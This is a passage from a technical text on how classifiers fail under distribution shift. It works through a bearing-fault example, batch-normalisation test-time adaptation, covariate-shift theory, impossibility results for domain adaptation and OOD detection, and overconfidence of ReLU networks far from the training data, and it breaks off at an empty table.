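| Inner race | 1,200 | 108.3 | 5.415 | Inner race | 99.6% |

This is the old classifier with its boundary converted from 135 Hz to 4.5 repeats per turn, so it needs no examples from 1,200 rpm. The conversion divides by rotation speed, a nuisance variable measured separately from the signal, which preserves the difference between the faults. Per-sample scaling can lose that difference because it divides by a statistic of the signal, which may contain information about the class.

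The repair depends on the speed measurement, but both faults stay on the correct side of the boundary if that measurement is wrong by up to about 20 per cent. If the tachometer sticks at 1,800 rpm while the shaft turns at 1,200, the inner-race fault is calculated as 108.3/30 = 3.61 repeats per turn, and the classifier makes the original mistake again.

Dividing by speed also only suits features that are proportional to speed. Each impact makes the metal ring at a frequency, perhaps 3,000 Hz, that depends on the machine's structure and not its speed. Rescaling the whole spectrum moves this ringing from 100 cycles per turn at 1,800 rpm to 150 at 1,200, a shift absent from the raw spectrum. Because the ratio looks the same at any speed, the system still needs a range check on the speed itself, in case the balls begin to slip at untested speeds.

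### Accuracy under different schemes

Ennadir, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Wary of Your Time Series Preprocessing*, analysed how scaling affects a Transformer, a type of network that relates all parts of a sequence to one another. They considered two recordings that differ by at most ε and asked how likely the network is to place them more than σ apart in its output. For a Transformer with one layer and d channels, they proved two upper bounds on this probability:

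separate constants for each channel: C (ε/σ) √(1/v₁² + … + 1/v_d²)

one constant for all channels: C (ε/σ) √d / v

Here v_i is the number that divides channel i, v is the shared divisor, and C depends on the network's weights. The proof subtracts one scaled recording from the other, which cancels the means and leaves the difference divided by v. It then multiplies this by the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance.

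If two channels have divisors of 1 and 100, the square root in the first bound is about 1. If they share a divisor of 100, the corresponding factor in the second bound is 0.014, about 70 times smaller. A loud channel can therefore drown out a quiet one when they share a constant, which is a good argument for separate constants. But a higher upper bound only allows the network to separate similar inputs and does not show that it will. The proof also scales both recordings with the same constants, so it does not cover scaling each recording with its own, which can make (1, 2, 3) identical to (10, 20, 30).

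Ennadir and colleagues included that case when they trained Transformers on standard data sets, five times for each scaling scheme. The table gives mean test accuracy in per cent for z-scoring with per-instance constants, z-scoring with global constants, and no scaling.

| Data set | Per-instance | Global | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| JapaneseVowels | 79.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |
| SelfRegulationSCP1 | 85.4 | 90.1 | 91.8 |
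| Heartbeat | 73.0 | 77.2 | 74.8 |
| PEMS-SF | 88.1 | 85.4 | 90.6 |
| Handwriting | 37.6 | 37.2 | 37.6 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 86.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |

JapaneseVowels shows the largest loss. The task is to recognise speakers from features of their voices, and the average level of those features probably helps to identify them. A second architecture, PatchTST, lost even more on this data set, scoring 70.4 per cent with per-instance scaling and 95.7 per cent with global scaling. SelfRegulationSCP1 contains brain recordings of people shifting a slow voltage up or down, so a loss there is also unsurprising.

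Ennadir and colleagues cite PEMS-SF and Handwriting as cases where per-instance scaling beats global scaling, but this evidence is weak. The 0.4-point gap on Handwriting is within the variation between runs, and the gap on PEMS-SF is not much larger than that. The UWaveGestureLibrary series were already normalised, so the choice of scaling made no difference.

All of these tests are in-distribution, so they measure how much useful information a scheme removes when the operating conditions stay the same. They can't show how much per-instance scaling would help if the microphone's gain changed after training, which is the situation Dau and colleagues had in mind.

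### Frozen statistics in batch normalisation

Since 2015 many networks have also normalised the features they compute internally. A batch normalisation layer z-scores each feature and then applies a scale γ and an offset β that the network learns:

y = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

During training, the layer computes μ and σ from the current batch of examples and keeps running averages of both. After training, it normally freezes these averages and uses them for every input, so the output for an image does not depend on the other images in its batch.

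The frozen values fit only data that resemble the training set. Suppose a feature had mean 10 and standard deviation 2 in training, and fog changes these to 6 and 1. With the frozen values, the normalised feature has mean −2 and standard deviation 0.5. If γ is 1 and β is 0, a feature that was positive about half the time in training is now almost never positive. Networks commonly set negative values to zero at the next step, so later layers receive almost nothing from this feature.

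In *LocalNorm*, Yin, Schaafsma and colleagues (2019) found that noise that left handwritten digits clearly visible reduced the accuracy of a network with frozen statistics from 99.6 to 44.7 per cent. Their own network reached 97.8 per cent on the same noisy digits. It was trained with several sets of statistics and computed new ones from each batch of test images.

In 2020 two groups showed that existing networks could benefit from new statistics without any retraining. This is a simple form of test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained classifier with the unlabelled data it meets in use. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, mixed the training statistics, marked s, with statistics from n test images, marked t:

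μ = N/(N + n) μ_s + n/(N + n) μ_t

σ² = N/(N + n) σ_s² + n/(N + n) σ_t²

N weights the training statistics as if N training images had been added to the test images. The layer uses only the test statistics when N = 0, and almost only the training statistics when N is very large. In the fog example, 64 test images and N = 16 give a mean of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8 and a variance of 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6. The average foggy value then becomes −0.63 instead of −2.

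Schneider and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, each at five strengths, to 50,000 photographs from 1,000 classes. A standard network, ResNet-50, scored 39.2 per cent with frozen statistics. Its accuracy rose to 48.6 per cent with statistics from batches of eight images and to 50.7 per cent with statistics from all images that shared a corruption. All 25 architectures they tried improved. The best of the specially hardened networks still improved from 65.2 to 70.3 per cent.

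New statistics add no knowledge about any class, so these gains imply that much of what the network needed was still present in its features, but at the wrong offset and scale. ResNet-50 still misclassifies about half of all images, and these remaining errors need another explanation.

### When new statistics fail

Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, obtained similar gains on ImageNet-C and looked for cases where the method fails. On ImageNet-v2, a set of new photographs collected in the same way as the original test images, using batch statistics lowered accuracy from 62.0 to 58.3 per cent. The training statistics were still accurate for these photographs, so replacing them with estimates from a small batch mainly added error.

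Large-scale pre-training also removed the benefit. Nado and colleagues found that new statistics made a network pre-trained on 300 million images perform worse, probably because those images already included many blurred and noisy pictures. Schneider and colleagues found no gain for networks pre-trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, and a slight loss for the largest.

The method also assumes that the images in a batch share a shift. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled all the corruptions together, it reduced the ResNet-50's error only from 61.1 to 60.9 per cent. The assumption holds for a camera in a sandstorm but not for a web service that receives photographs from thousands of phones. Where the shift is stable, a system can estimate the statistics once and keep them, which also stops one user's result from depending on another user's image. Nado and colleagues did this with the first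 batch of each corruption and lost very little performance.

Small batches give unreliable estimates. The average of n independent values has a standard error of σ/√n, which is half a standard deviation for four values and a tenth for 100. In an image network, each feature also takes a value at many positions in the picture, so a single large image can be enough. With statistics from one image at a time, Yin and colleagues' method scored 88.4 per cent on large photographs of cars but 32.3 per cent on the small CIFAR-10 images, where it scored 91.2 per cent with batches.

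A batch with an unusual mixture of classes can cause errors even if it is large. Suppose a feature averages 1 for faulty machines and −1 for healthy ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class, and a classifier reports a fault when the normalised feature is positive. With equal classes in training, the mean is 0 and the frozen classifier is 97.7 per cent accurate. If 90 per cent of a batch is faulty, the batch mean is 0.8. Subtracting it moves the boundary to 0.8, so the classifier misses about a third of the faults and its accuracy drops to 69 per cent. If the whole batch is faulty, it misses half of them, even though nothing about the machines or the sensors has changed. A monitor that processes consecutive recordings from one machine will constantly receive such batches, because a machine's condition rarely changes from one second to the next.

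The results on larger changes of scene are mixed. You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, trained networks on several image collections and tested them on another. New statistics reduced average accuracy from 77.2 to 57.9 per cent on VLCS, which combines four photograph collections, and by 1.6 points on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. When they trained a new final layer on the labelled test features, it made fewer errors with the new statistics than with the old. The features had apparently become better suited to the new images but no longer matched the original final layer.

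The remedy proposed by You and colleagues keeps 90 per cent of the weight on the training statistics. For a batch of 64 images, this corresponds to N = 576 in Schneider and colleagues' formula, well above the 8 to 128 they recommended for small batches. The right mixture evidently depends on the kind of shift, and a developer without labels from the new condition cannot tune the mixture for it.

### Adapting weights by entropy

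Tent, a method from 2021, goes a step further and changes some of the network's weights. It takes μ and σ from the test batch, then adjusts γ and β to reduce the entropy of the softmax probabilities:

H = −Σ_k p_k log p_k

Entropy is low when the classifier is confident. For two classes with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. Reducing entropy shifts uncertain predictions further towards the most probable class, which helps if that class is usually correct.

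In *Test-time Batch Normalization* (2022), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested how much this depends on the statistics. CIFAR-10-C is CIFAR-10 with the same kinds of corruption as ImageNet-C.

| Statistics | Tent | PACS accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No | 84.7 | 11.2 |
| Training | Yes | 84.6 | 17.7 |
| Test batch | No | 85.6 | 10.9 |
| Test batch | Yes | 90.2 | 9.2 |

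Tent improved both results when it used test-batch statistics, but with training statistics it raised the error on corrupted images by more than half. Yang and colleagues traced much of the benefit to the way batch statistics link the images during adaptation. When they left each image's effect on the shared mean and standard deviation out of its weight adjustments, Tent's gain on PACS fell from 4.6 to 2 points. With new statistics alone, they found a gain of 0.9 points on PACS, while You and colleagues had found a loss of 1.6, so the effect of new statistics on that benchmark is small and its direction is uncertain.

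Entropy does not measure whether a classifier's answers are correct. A classifier that assigns every input to one class with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value. Lowering the entropy also cannot correct confident errors. The original bearing classifier gave its wrong answer at 1,200 rpm with 99.5 per cent confidence, and lowering the entropy could only raise that confidence.

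### Adaptation in 2025 and 2026

Replacing batch statistics has become less relevant to the largest classifiers. Many of them are Transformers, which usually use layer normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and standard deviation from each input's own features, so there are no frozen batch statistics to replace. A method like Tent can still adjust the learned scales and offsets, with the same risk of reinforcing errors. These classifiers have also often had the kind of broad pre-training that already removed the benefit of new statistics in 2020.

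For time series, it has become common to normalise each input with constants computed from that input. In *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025) compared seven schemes in four forecasting models trained on many data sets at once. They withheld one data set at a time, covering weather, electricity or Turkish power demand, and tested the models on it. Without scaling, the average error was 9.38 times that of a simple baseline forecast. Z-scoring each window of data with its own mean and standard deviation reduced this ratio to 1.02, the lowest of the seven.

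Models trained with z-scores from whole data sets came close, at 1.06. At test time, however, Ahmed and colleagues normalised these models' inputs with the current window's constants too, because a model used on a new source has no others. The ranking also varied among the four models. Chronos, which converts values into a fixed vocabulary of tokens, did slightly better with data-set constants in training (0.78) than with window constants (0.85).

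This is strong evidence that per-window scaling helps when a new source has a different scale, which the in-distribution tests of Ennadir and colleagues could not show. But a forecaster can restore the level by multiplying its output by the window's standard deviation and adding the mean. A classifier outputs a class, so it cannot do this, and any information in the level is lost. A developer can supply the window's mean and standard deviation as two extra inputs, which makes the worn bearing distinguishable from the sound one again, but a change of gain then moves those inputs outside the training range.

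## What statistics can guarantee under a shift, from 2000

Without labels from a new condition, a developer cannot predict whether recomputed batch statistics will help or hurt. From 2000, statisticians and learning theorists worked out the assumptions a developer needs for a guarantee. The earliest method assumes covariate shift and handles operating values that are rare in training but common in use.

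### Weighting the training data

In 2000 the statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed weighting each training example by how much more common its input is in deployment than in training. If p(x) is the density of the training inputs and q(x) that of the deployment inputs, the weight is w(x) = q(x)/p(x). *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) restates the identity behind the method. If the expected loss at input x is ℓ(x), then

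average loss in deployment = ∫ ℓ(x) q(x) dx = ∫ w(x) ℓ(x) p(x) dx

The right-hand side is a weighted average over training inputs. The step is valid because covariate shift leaves P(y | x) unchanged, so a given classifier has the same expected loss at x in both conditions.

Suppose a machine runs at two speeds, and their shares are reversed after training:

| Speed (rpm) | Share in training | Share in deployment | Weight | Error at this speed |
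|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 0.25 | 2% |
| 1,500 | 20% | 80% | 4 | 20% |

The average error is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6 per cent in training and 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 20 = 16.4 per cent in deployment. Weighting the training errors gives the deployment figure, 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 + 0.2 × 4 × 20 = 16.4 per cent, without using any labels from deployment.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because the 200 or so recordings at 1,500 rpm have to represent 80 per cent of future use. With 1,000 labelled recordings in the training proportions, the weighted estimate has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for 1,000 labelled recordings from deployment. *Stratified Learning* (2021) cites an analysis in which large weights make predictions unreliable. Shimodaira's remedy, which *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes, raises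 the weights to a power between 0 and 1. A power of 0.5 turns weights of 0.25 and 4 into 0.5 and 2. After rescaling to an average weight of 1, the estimate is 11.0 per cent, which varies less from sample to sample but is too low.

Developers can also use the weights during training. This matters mainly when the model is too simple to represent the correct rule at both speeds and has to compromise between them. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) argues that ordinary unweighted training suffices for a model that can represent the correct rule.

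Counting recordings gives the ratio for two speeds but not for images or spectra. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) instead trains a second classifier to separate training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two sets are equally large and this classifier gives x a probability c of coming from deployment, the weight for x is c/(1 − c). At 1,500 rpm c is 0.8, which gives the correct weight of 4. The paper's guarantee requires truncating the largest weights. Much of the theory assumes that the ratio is bounded or known exactly, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) aims to remove the need for either assumption.

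### A speed with no training data

Suppose the machine now spends 10 per cent of its time at 2,000 rpm, a speed absent from training, and 70 per cent at 1,500. The weight for the new speed is 0.1/0, which is undefined, and there is no training example to apply it to. The other two speeds contribute 0.8 × 0.25 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 20 = 14.4 percentage points to the total error rate. The error rate at 2,000 rpm could be from 0 to 100 per cent, so the total lies between 14.4 and 24.4 per cent. More data from the old speeds can't narrow that interval. If the machine ran only at 2,000 rpm, the interval would be 0 to 100 per cent.

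The weights now average 0.9 over the training data instead of 1, which is one warning sign. Software that rescales them to average 1 hides this sign and reports an error of 16.0 per cent.

Theorists often exclude this case by assumption. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) notes that the assumption is called absolute continuity in measure theory, positivity in causal inference and support overlap in importance sampling. The later version of that work, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026), shows that missing overlap also undermines the distinction between covariate and concept shift. The training distribution does not determine P(y | x) in a region it does not cover. Any value there is consistent with the training distribution, so whether the rule has changed there is undefined.

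### A bound from unlabelled inputs

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, gave a bound that requires neither overlap nor covariate shift. Write S for the source, or training, condition and T for the target, or deployment, condition. For every classifier h in a chosen class H,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

apart from a sampling term that shrinks as the unlabelled samples grow. The source error ε_S(h) is what an ordinary test measures. The divergence d compares the two sets of inputs. For any pair of classifiers in H, take the difference between how often they disagree on S and how often they disagree on T; d is twice the largest such difference. It requires no labels, and developers approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The last term, λ, is the smallest total of source error and target error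 that any single classifier in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on T. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their disagreement on S plus ½ d. Their disagreement on S is at most the sum of their source errors, and the source and target errors of h* add up to λ.

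A short spectrum cannot separate the bearing classifier's two confusable faults, so both count here as repeating at 108 Hz. Half the source inputs are then at 108 Hz (outer race) and half at 162 Hz (inner race), while half the target inputs are at 72 Hz (outer race) and half at 108 Hz (inner race). H contains every threshold on the repeat rate. The source error is 0. Two thresholds on either side of 162 Hz disagree on half the source inputs and no target inputs, and no pair does better, so ½ d is 0.5. Every classifier mislabels the 108 Hz inputs in either the source or the target, so λ is also 0.5. These add up to a bound of 100 per cent, while the true target error is 50 per cent.

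Nobody can estimate λ without target labels. If the target recordings at 72 and 108 Hz had both come from outer-race faults, the unlabelled inputs would be the same, yet the threshold at 135 Hz would be correct everywhere and λ would be 0. The bearing's geometry rules this case out, but an algorithm that receives only the repeat rates does not have that information.

The divergence can also be far too pessimistic. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives the example of cat and dog photographs whose top-left pixel is always red in training and always yellow afterwards. If some pair of classifiers in H disagrees exactly when that pixel is yellow, ½ d reaches 1 and the bound is useless, although no one expects a practical classifier to fail because of one pixel.

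### Assumptions that are not enough

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that, in general, no algorithm can escape these terms by using the unlabelled target inputs. The paper considered three assumptions, two at a time.

| Assumptions kept | Assumption dropped | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Small divergence, small λ | Covariate shift | Ordinary training succeeds |
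| Covariate shift, small divergence | Small λ | Any algorithm can fail |
| Covariate shift, small λ | Small divergence | Any algorithm can fail |

Failure here means that, for any algorithm and any sample sizes, some possible set of correct labels gives the algorithm an error of at least 50 per cent on the target distribution, with probability at least one half.

Their construction without a small λ can be illustrated with machine speeds. A developer trains a classifier on recordings from healthy machines at 1,010, 1,030, 1,050 rpm and so on, then deploys it at 1,020, 1,040, 1,060 rpm and so on. The two sets of speeds alternate closely, so the divergence for thresholds on speed is small. The deployed machines might all be healthy or all be faulty. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no speed occurs in both sets and so their labels cannot contradict each other. The algorithm receives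 identical data in both cases and must return the same classifier. That classifier's error rates in the two cases add up to 100 per cent, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more.

When the divergence is not small, importance weighting can increase the deployment error. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with correct label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 elsewhere. Each available classifier predicts 1 below some threshold and 0 above it. The best threshold in training is 0.7, which misclassifies only the top tenth of the inputs. All deployment inputs come from that top tenth. If their label is still 1, weighting moves the threshold up and cuts the deployment error from 100 per cent to almost nothing. If their label has changed to 0, the same weighting raises the error from nothing to almost 100 per cent. The changed label violates covariate shift, but the proof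 restores the assumption by alternating training and deployment points within the top tenth.

Requiring the supports to overlap doesn't restore the guarantee. Ben-David and colleagues point out that giving every missing point a very small training probability meets the requirement, but the same problem remains. For example, a sample of 1,000 recordings will almost never contain a speed that occurs once in a million recordings.

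*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (July 2026) extends the pattern to classifiers that return a set of candidate classes, which must contain the correct class at a stated rate within every class. Unlabelled target inputs are not enough for a useful guarantee of this kind if inputs and labels may shift together. They are enough under covariate shift with overlapping support. They are also enough under label shift, in which the class frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each class does not, provided every class still occurs.

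### Whether OOD detection can be learned

A developer might settle for a detector that only recognises foreign inputs. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined whether such a detector can be learned from training data that contain no foreign inputs. They call detection learnable if, for every pair of ordinary and foreign distributions under consideration, the same algorithm approaches the lowest error its class of detectors allows as the training data grow.

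If the pairs are unrestricted, detection is not learnable for any non-trivial class of detectors. If ordinary and foreign inputs can both appear at 108 Hz, the best decision there depends on how common the foreign ones are, and the training data contain no information about that.

Fang and colleagues proved that detection generally remains unlearnable for a class of classifiers with finite VC dimension, even when ordinary and foreign inputs never overlap. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes ordinary classification learnable. Standard neural networks have one, so the result applies to most practical detectors.

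*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of their paper, gives similar impossibility results for AUROC and describes cases where detection succeeds. If the ordinary data come from a finite list of distributions, detection is learnable exactly when a single detector can be nearly optimal both on the ordinary inputs and on every foreign distribution that might accompany them. For fully connected networks, when the ordinary and foreign distributions have non-overlapping supports, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital photographs technically meet this condition, but there are 256^3072 possible images in the CIFAR-10 format, so the result gives no guarantee at realistic sample sizes.

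Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that non-overlapping supports do not suffice even with unlimited freedom in choosing the detector. But adding one more assumption often makes detection possible, and the resulting detectors are familiar:

| Added assumption | Detector that then works |
|---|---|
| Foreign inputs lie more than a known distance τ from ordinary ones | Accept inputs within τ of a training example |
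| The density of ordinary inputs varies smoothly, at a known maximum rate | Accept inputs where the estimated density is high enough |
| The ordinary support is convex, and the inputs have a density | Accept inputs inside the convex hull of the training data |

These are essentially Kramer's distance cutoff, Bishop's density threshold and the hull test. If the ordinary inputs lie in a region of known size, there is also a sample size that is large enough for the distance and density detectors under every permitted distribution. There is no such sample size for the hull detector. For instance, when nearly all the data lie close to a circle, most of them can fall outside the hull of a finite sample.

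The distance rule fails in practice on the bearing example. The inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm is so close to the training data that τ would have to be smaller than the smallest distance a short spectrum can resolve.

### Learners that may refuse to answer

Another line of theory gives the learner unlabelled deployment inputs and lets it refuse to classify them. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions. A PQ learner, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 2020, refuses individual inputs. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, it refuses at most 5 per cent of inputs from the training distribution, and it accepts and misclassifies at most 5 per cent of deployment inputs. It may refuse every input from a new speed. A TDS learner (for "testable distribution shift") either refuses the whole deployment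 set or returns a classifier with at most 5 per cent error on it. It must return a classifier if nothing has shifted.

Klivans and colleagues proved that any efficient TDS learner can be turned into an efficient PQ learner. When a TDS learner refuses a deployment sample, it has distinguished that sample from a training sample. Replacing the inputs of one sample with those of the other, one at a time, yields a weak test of whether a single input came from training or deployment. Many such tests together divide the input space into regions, and the PQ learner refuses inputs from regions where deployment inputs vastly outnumber training inputs. Because of the equivalence, known hardness results for PQ learning also apply to TDS learning, even for rules that split the inputs with a single plane. Efficient learning then needs either assumptions about the training distribution or, as the same paper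 shows for planes, the ability to request labels for chosen inputs before deployment.

These guarantees assume that one fixed rule, from a class known in advance, gives the correct label in both conditions. No such rule exists for a bearing classifier that uses only the repeat rate. Where no rule is perfect, the guarantees in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) are relative to λ, so they again depend on a term that nobody can measure without target labels.

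### Assumptions that reach beyond the data

Outside the support of the training data, any guarantee must rest on an assumption about the labels, because there are no data there to learn them from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, warns that the most common mistake is to name a shift without checking whether the stability it assumes is believable.

Smoothness is one candidate. Chen and Xia match training inputs with nearby deployment inputs so as to keep the total distance small. Their bound has the form

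target error ≤ source error + A × (distance between matched inputs) + B × (difference between their labels)

where A and B reflect how quickly the loss can change with the input and with the label. For the alternating speeds above, matched inputs are about 10 rpm apart, and the label difference is 0 if the deployed machines are healthy and 1 if they are faulty. This quantity makes sense without overlapping supports, but measuring it takes deployment labels. A developer without them has to assume that labels change slowly with speed, which is easier to defend over 10 rpm than over 600.

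Aaronson and colleagues assume that the correct rule is sparse, meaning that it depends on only a few features. If it uses at most k of n features, roughly (d + k log n)/ε training examples ensure that every k-feature rule that fits them all has error at most ε, where d is the VC dimension of rules on k features. The same guarantee holds in deployment if the features used by the learned and correct rules have the same joint distribution as in training, however much the other features change. The condition must include the learned rule's features because a rule that reverses its answer whenever the top-left pixel turns yellow also fits the red-pixel photographs.

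For the bearing, a physical law gives the right feature, the number of repeats per shaft turn. If the balls do not slip and each fault is as common at 1,200 rpm as at 1,800 rpm, this feature has the same distribution at both speeds, even though the speeds do not overlap. An engineer can justify this assumption from the bearing's dimensions. Methods covered in a later section instead try to learn such invariances from data collected under several training conditions.

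### Real shifts and the worst case

All the impossibility proofs let an adversary choose the labels. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that real labels are not chosen to defeat a particular classifier. They note that test accuracy under a shift would otherwise be exactly zero.

One way to bound a classifier's error in deployment is to consider the worst case among simple classifiers rather than among all possible labelings. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on training inputs and disagree with it as often as possible on deployment inputs. Apart from a sampling term, the bound is the source error plus the difference between the critic's disagreement rates in deployment and in training. The method assumes that the original classifier's error rate rises no more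 between training and deployment than the critic's disagreement rate does.

On 11 image collections, including satellite and medical images, the bound held for every shift when the critic used the network's full features, and for 98.9 per cent of shifts when it used only the logits. The bound was conservative, differing from the true error by an average of 28 percentage points with the features and 15 with the logits. When training had deliberately made source and target features hard to tell apart, the logit version held for only 75 per cent of shifts, as Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted it would fail in such cases. These results are good evidence that ordinary changes in photographs are much milder than the theorems allow.

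But a picture of a dog usually remains recognisable as a dog wherever it was taken, and the bearing data lack this property. Suppose every deployment recording comes from an inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm, as might happen if the system monitors one damaged machine. All the inputs are then at 108 Hz, where the classifier outputs "outer race", so its error is 100 per cent. A critic that disagrees at 108 Hz disagrees on all the deployment inputs but also on half the training inputs, a difference of 50 percentage points. No critic, however complex, can exceed that difference, because every critic gives the same output for identical inputs. The bound is therefore about 50 per cent, half the true error. An ordinary change of speed can cause this shift without an adversary if the classifier does not receive the speed.

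A few labelled examples from deployment would expose the problem immediately. If an engineer checks 50 randomly chosen recordings from a new condition and finds 10 misclassified, the estimated error rate there is 20 per cent, with a standard error of 5.7 points. This estimate is valid whatever kind of shift caused the errors.

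## How classifiers behave far from their training data, from 2014

When a developer has no labelled examples from a new condition, the most convenient warning of failure is a drop in the classifier's confidence. This works only if confidence falls as inputs move away from the training data. Since 2014, researchers have proved that confidence can instead rise to near certainty, and have also measured many cases in which it falls.

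### Unrecognisable images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for images that networks would classify with near certainty. They started from random images, changed parts of them at random, and kept a changed image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than it had given any earlier image. A network that misclassified fewer than 1 per cent of handwritten digits soon classified patterns of static as each of the ten digits with 99.99 per cent confidence.

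AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes, was harder to fool by changing pixels independently. After 20,000 generations of search, the median confidence across classes was 21.59 per cent, although images for 45 classes reached 99 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues then generated each image with a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces regular patterns. The median rose to 88.11 per cent, similar to the median for real photographs. Many patterns contained a fragment of the object, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. Repeating the fragment often raised the confidence slightly.

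Their explanation resembles what Kramer had shown for sigmoid networks in 1992. The region a classifier assigns to a class can be much larger than the part its training examples occupy, so the classifier can assign high confidence to an image that is deep inside the region but far from every example.

Retraining with the fooling images as an extra class did not help on digits, even after 15 rounds, by which point these images made up a quarter of the training set. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the results differed because regular patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Averaging three different networks was a weak defence, because the search still found images classified with at least 90 per cent confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

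These experiments prove that such images exist, but not that a camera will ever produce one. However, random noise can have the same effect without any search. In *Generalization is not a universal guarantee* (2025), a classifier assigned perfect confidence to images of unnormalised noise. These images were easily detected by combining their distance to the nearest training examples with a second network's error in reconstructing them.

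### Confidence along a ray

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that extreme confidence follows from the most common kind of network. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs and outputs max(0, u), so it is either on, passing u along, or off. The proof has four steps:

1. As long as the same units stay on, the network is a linear function of its input plus a constant. The logit of class k is v_k · x + a_k, where v_k is a row of slopes and a_k an offset.
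2. N units have at most 2^N patterns of on and off, so the input space divides into finitely many such regions. Each is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex.
3. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it outwards along a ray. The ray cannot leave a convex region and later re-enter it, and there are finitely many regions, so it eventually enters one that it never leaves.
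4. In that last region, the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k, which changes in proportion to α. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of all the others, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

For two classes, suppose the logit difference in the last region is 2x − 1. The confidence is 0.73 at x = 1, where the difference is 1, and 0.9999 at x = 5, where the difference is 9. A common correction for overconfidence divides all logits by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 10, the confidence at x = 5 drops to 0.71, but at x = 50 it is again above 0.9999. Chow's rule, which rejects low-confidence inputs, also fails because confidence is high far from the training data.

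The theorem requires that the input space be unbounded and that no two rows v_k in the same region be identical. A network whose only hidden unit computes max(0, x) breaks the second condition for negative x, because the unit is off and every row is zero. Its logits are constant there, so confidence does not grow. Hein and colleagues consider identical rows very unlikely in a normally trained network. Even when both conditions hold, the theorem does not cover the rare directions in which two classes tie for the largest slope.

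The first condition excludes images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, but many sensor readings have no such limit. If a vibration sensor's gain increases, every recording moves outwards along the kind of ray used in the proof. Clipping the readings would stop this movement, but it would also hide the change in gain.

Hein and colleagues tested the construction by multiplying noise images by a growing factor. A network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 99.9 per cent confidence at a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the enlarged images back into the valid pixel range, the network still wrongly gave 99.9 per cent of them confidence above 95 per cent. The theorem does not cover images within that range.

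### Radial basis functions and training on noise

The same paper contains a contrasting theorem for radial basis function networks, which supports Kramer and Leonard's case for classifiers based on distance. Each logit is a weighted sum of terms exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), one for each training input x_l. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input, and let A be the largest total difference between the weights of any two classes. With K classes, every class probability is within ε of 1/K if

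r² ≥ (1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε))

With two classes, γ = 1, A = 10 and ε = 0.01, this requires a distance of about 2.5, beyond which both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51. The guarantee covers only inputs beyond that distance, so it would not lower the classifier's confidence on the inner-race fault at 1,200 rpm, whose repeat rate is almost identical to a training value.

Hein and colleagues proposed changing how ordinary networks are trained. Half of each batch consists of noise images, for which the network learns to give all classes equal probability. A stronger version, called ACET, first alters each noise image within a fixed limit to make the network as confident as possible, then trains on the altered image. The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 classes, where equal probabilities mean a confidence of 0.1.

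| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
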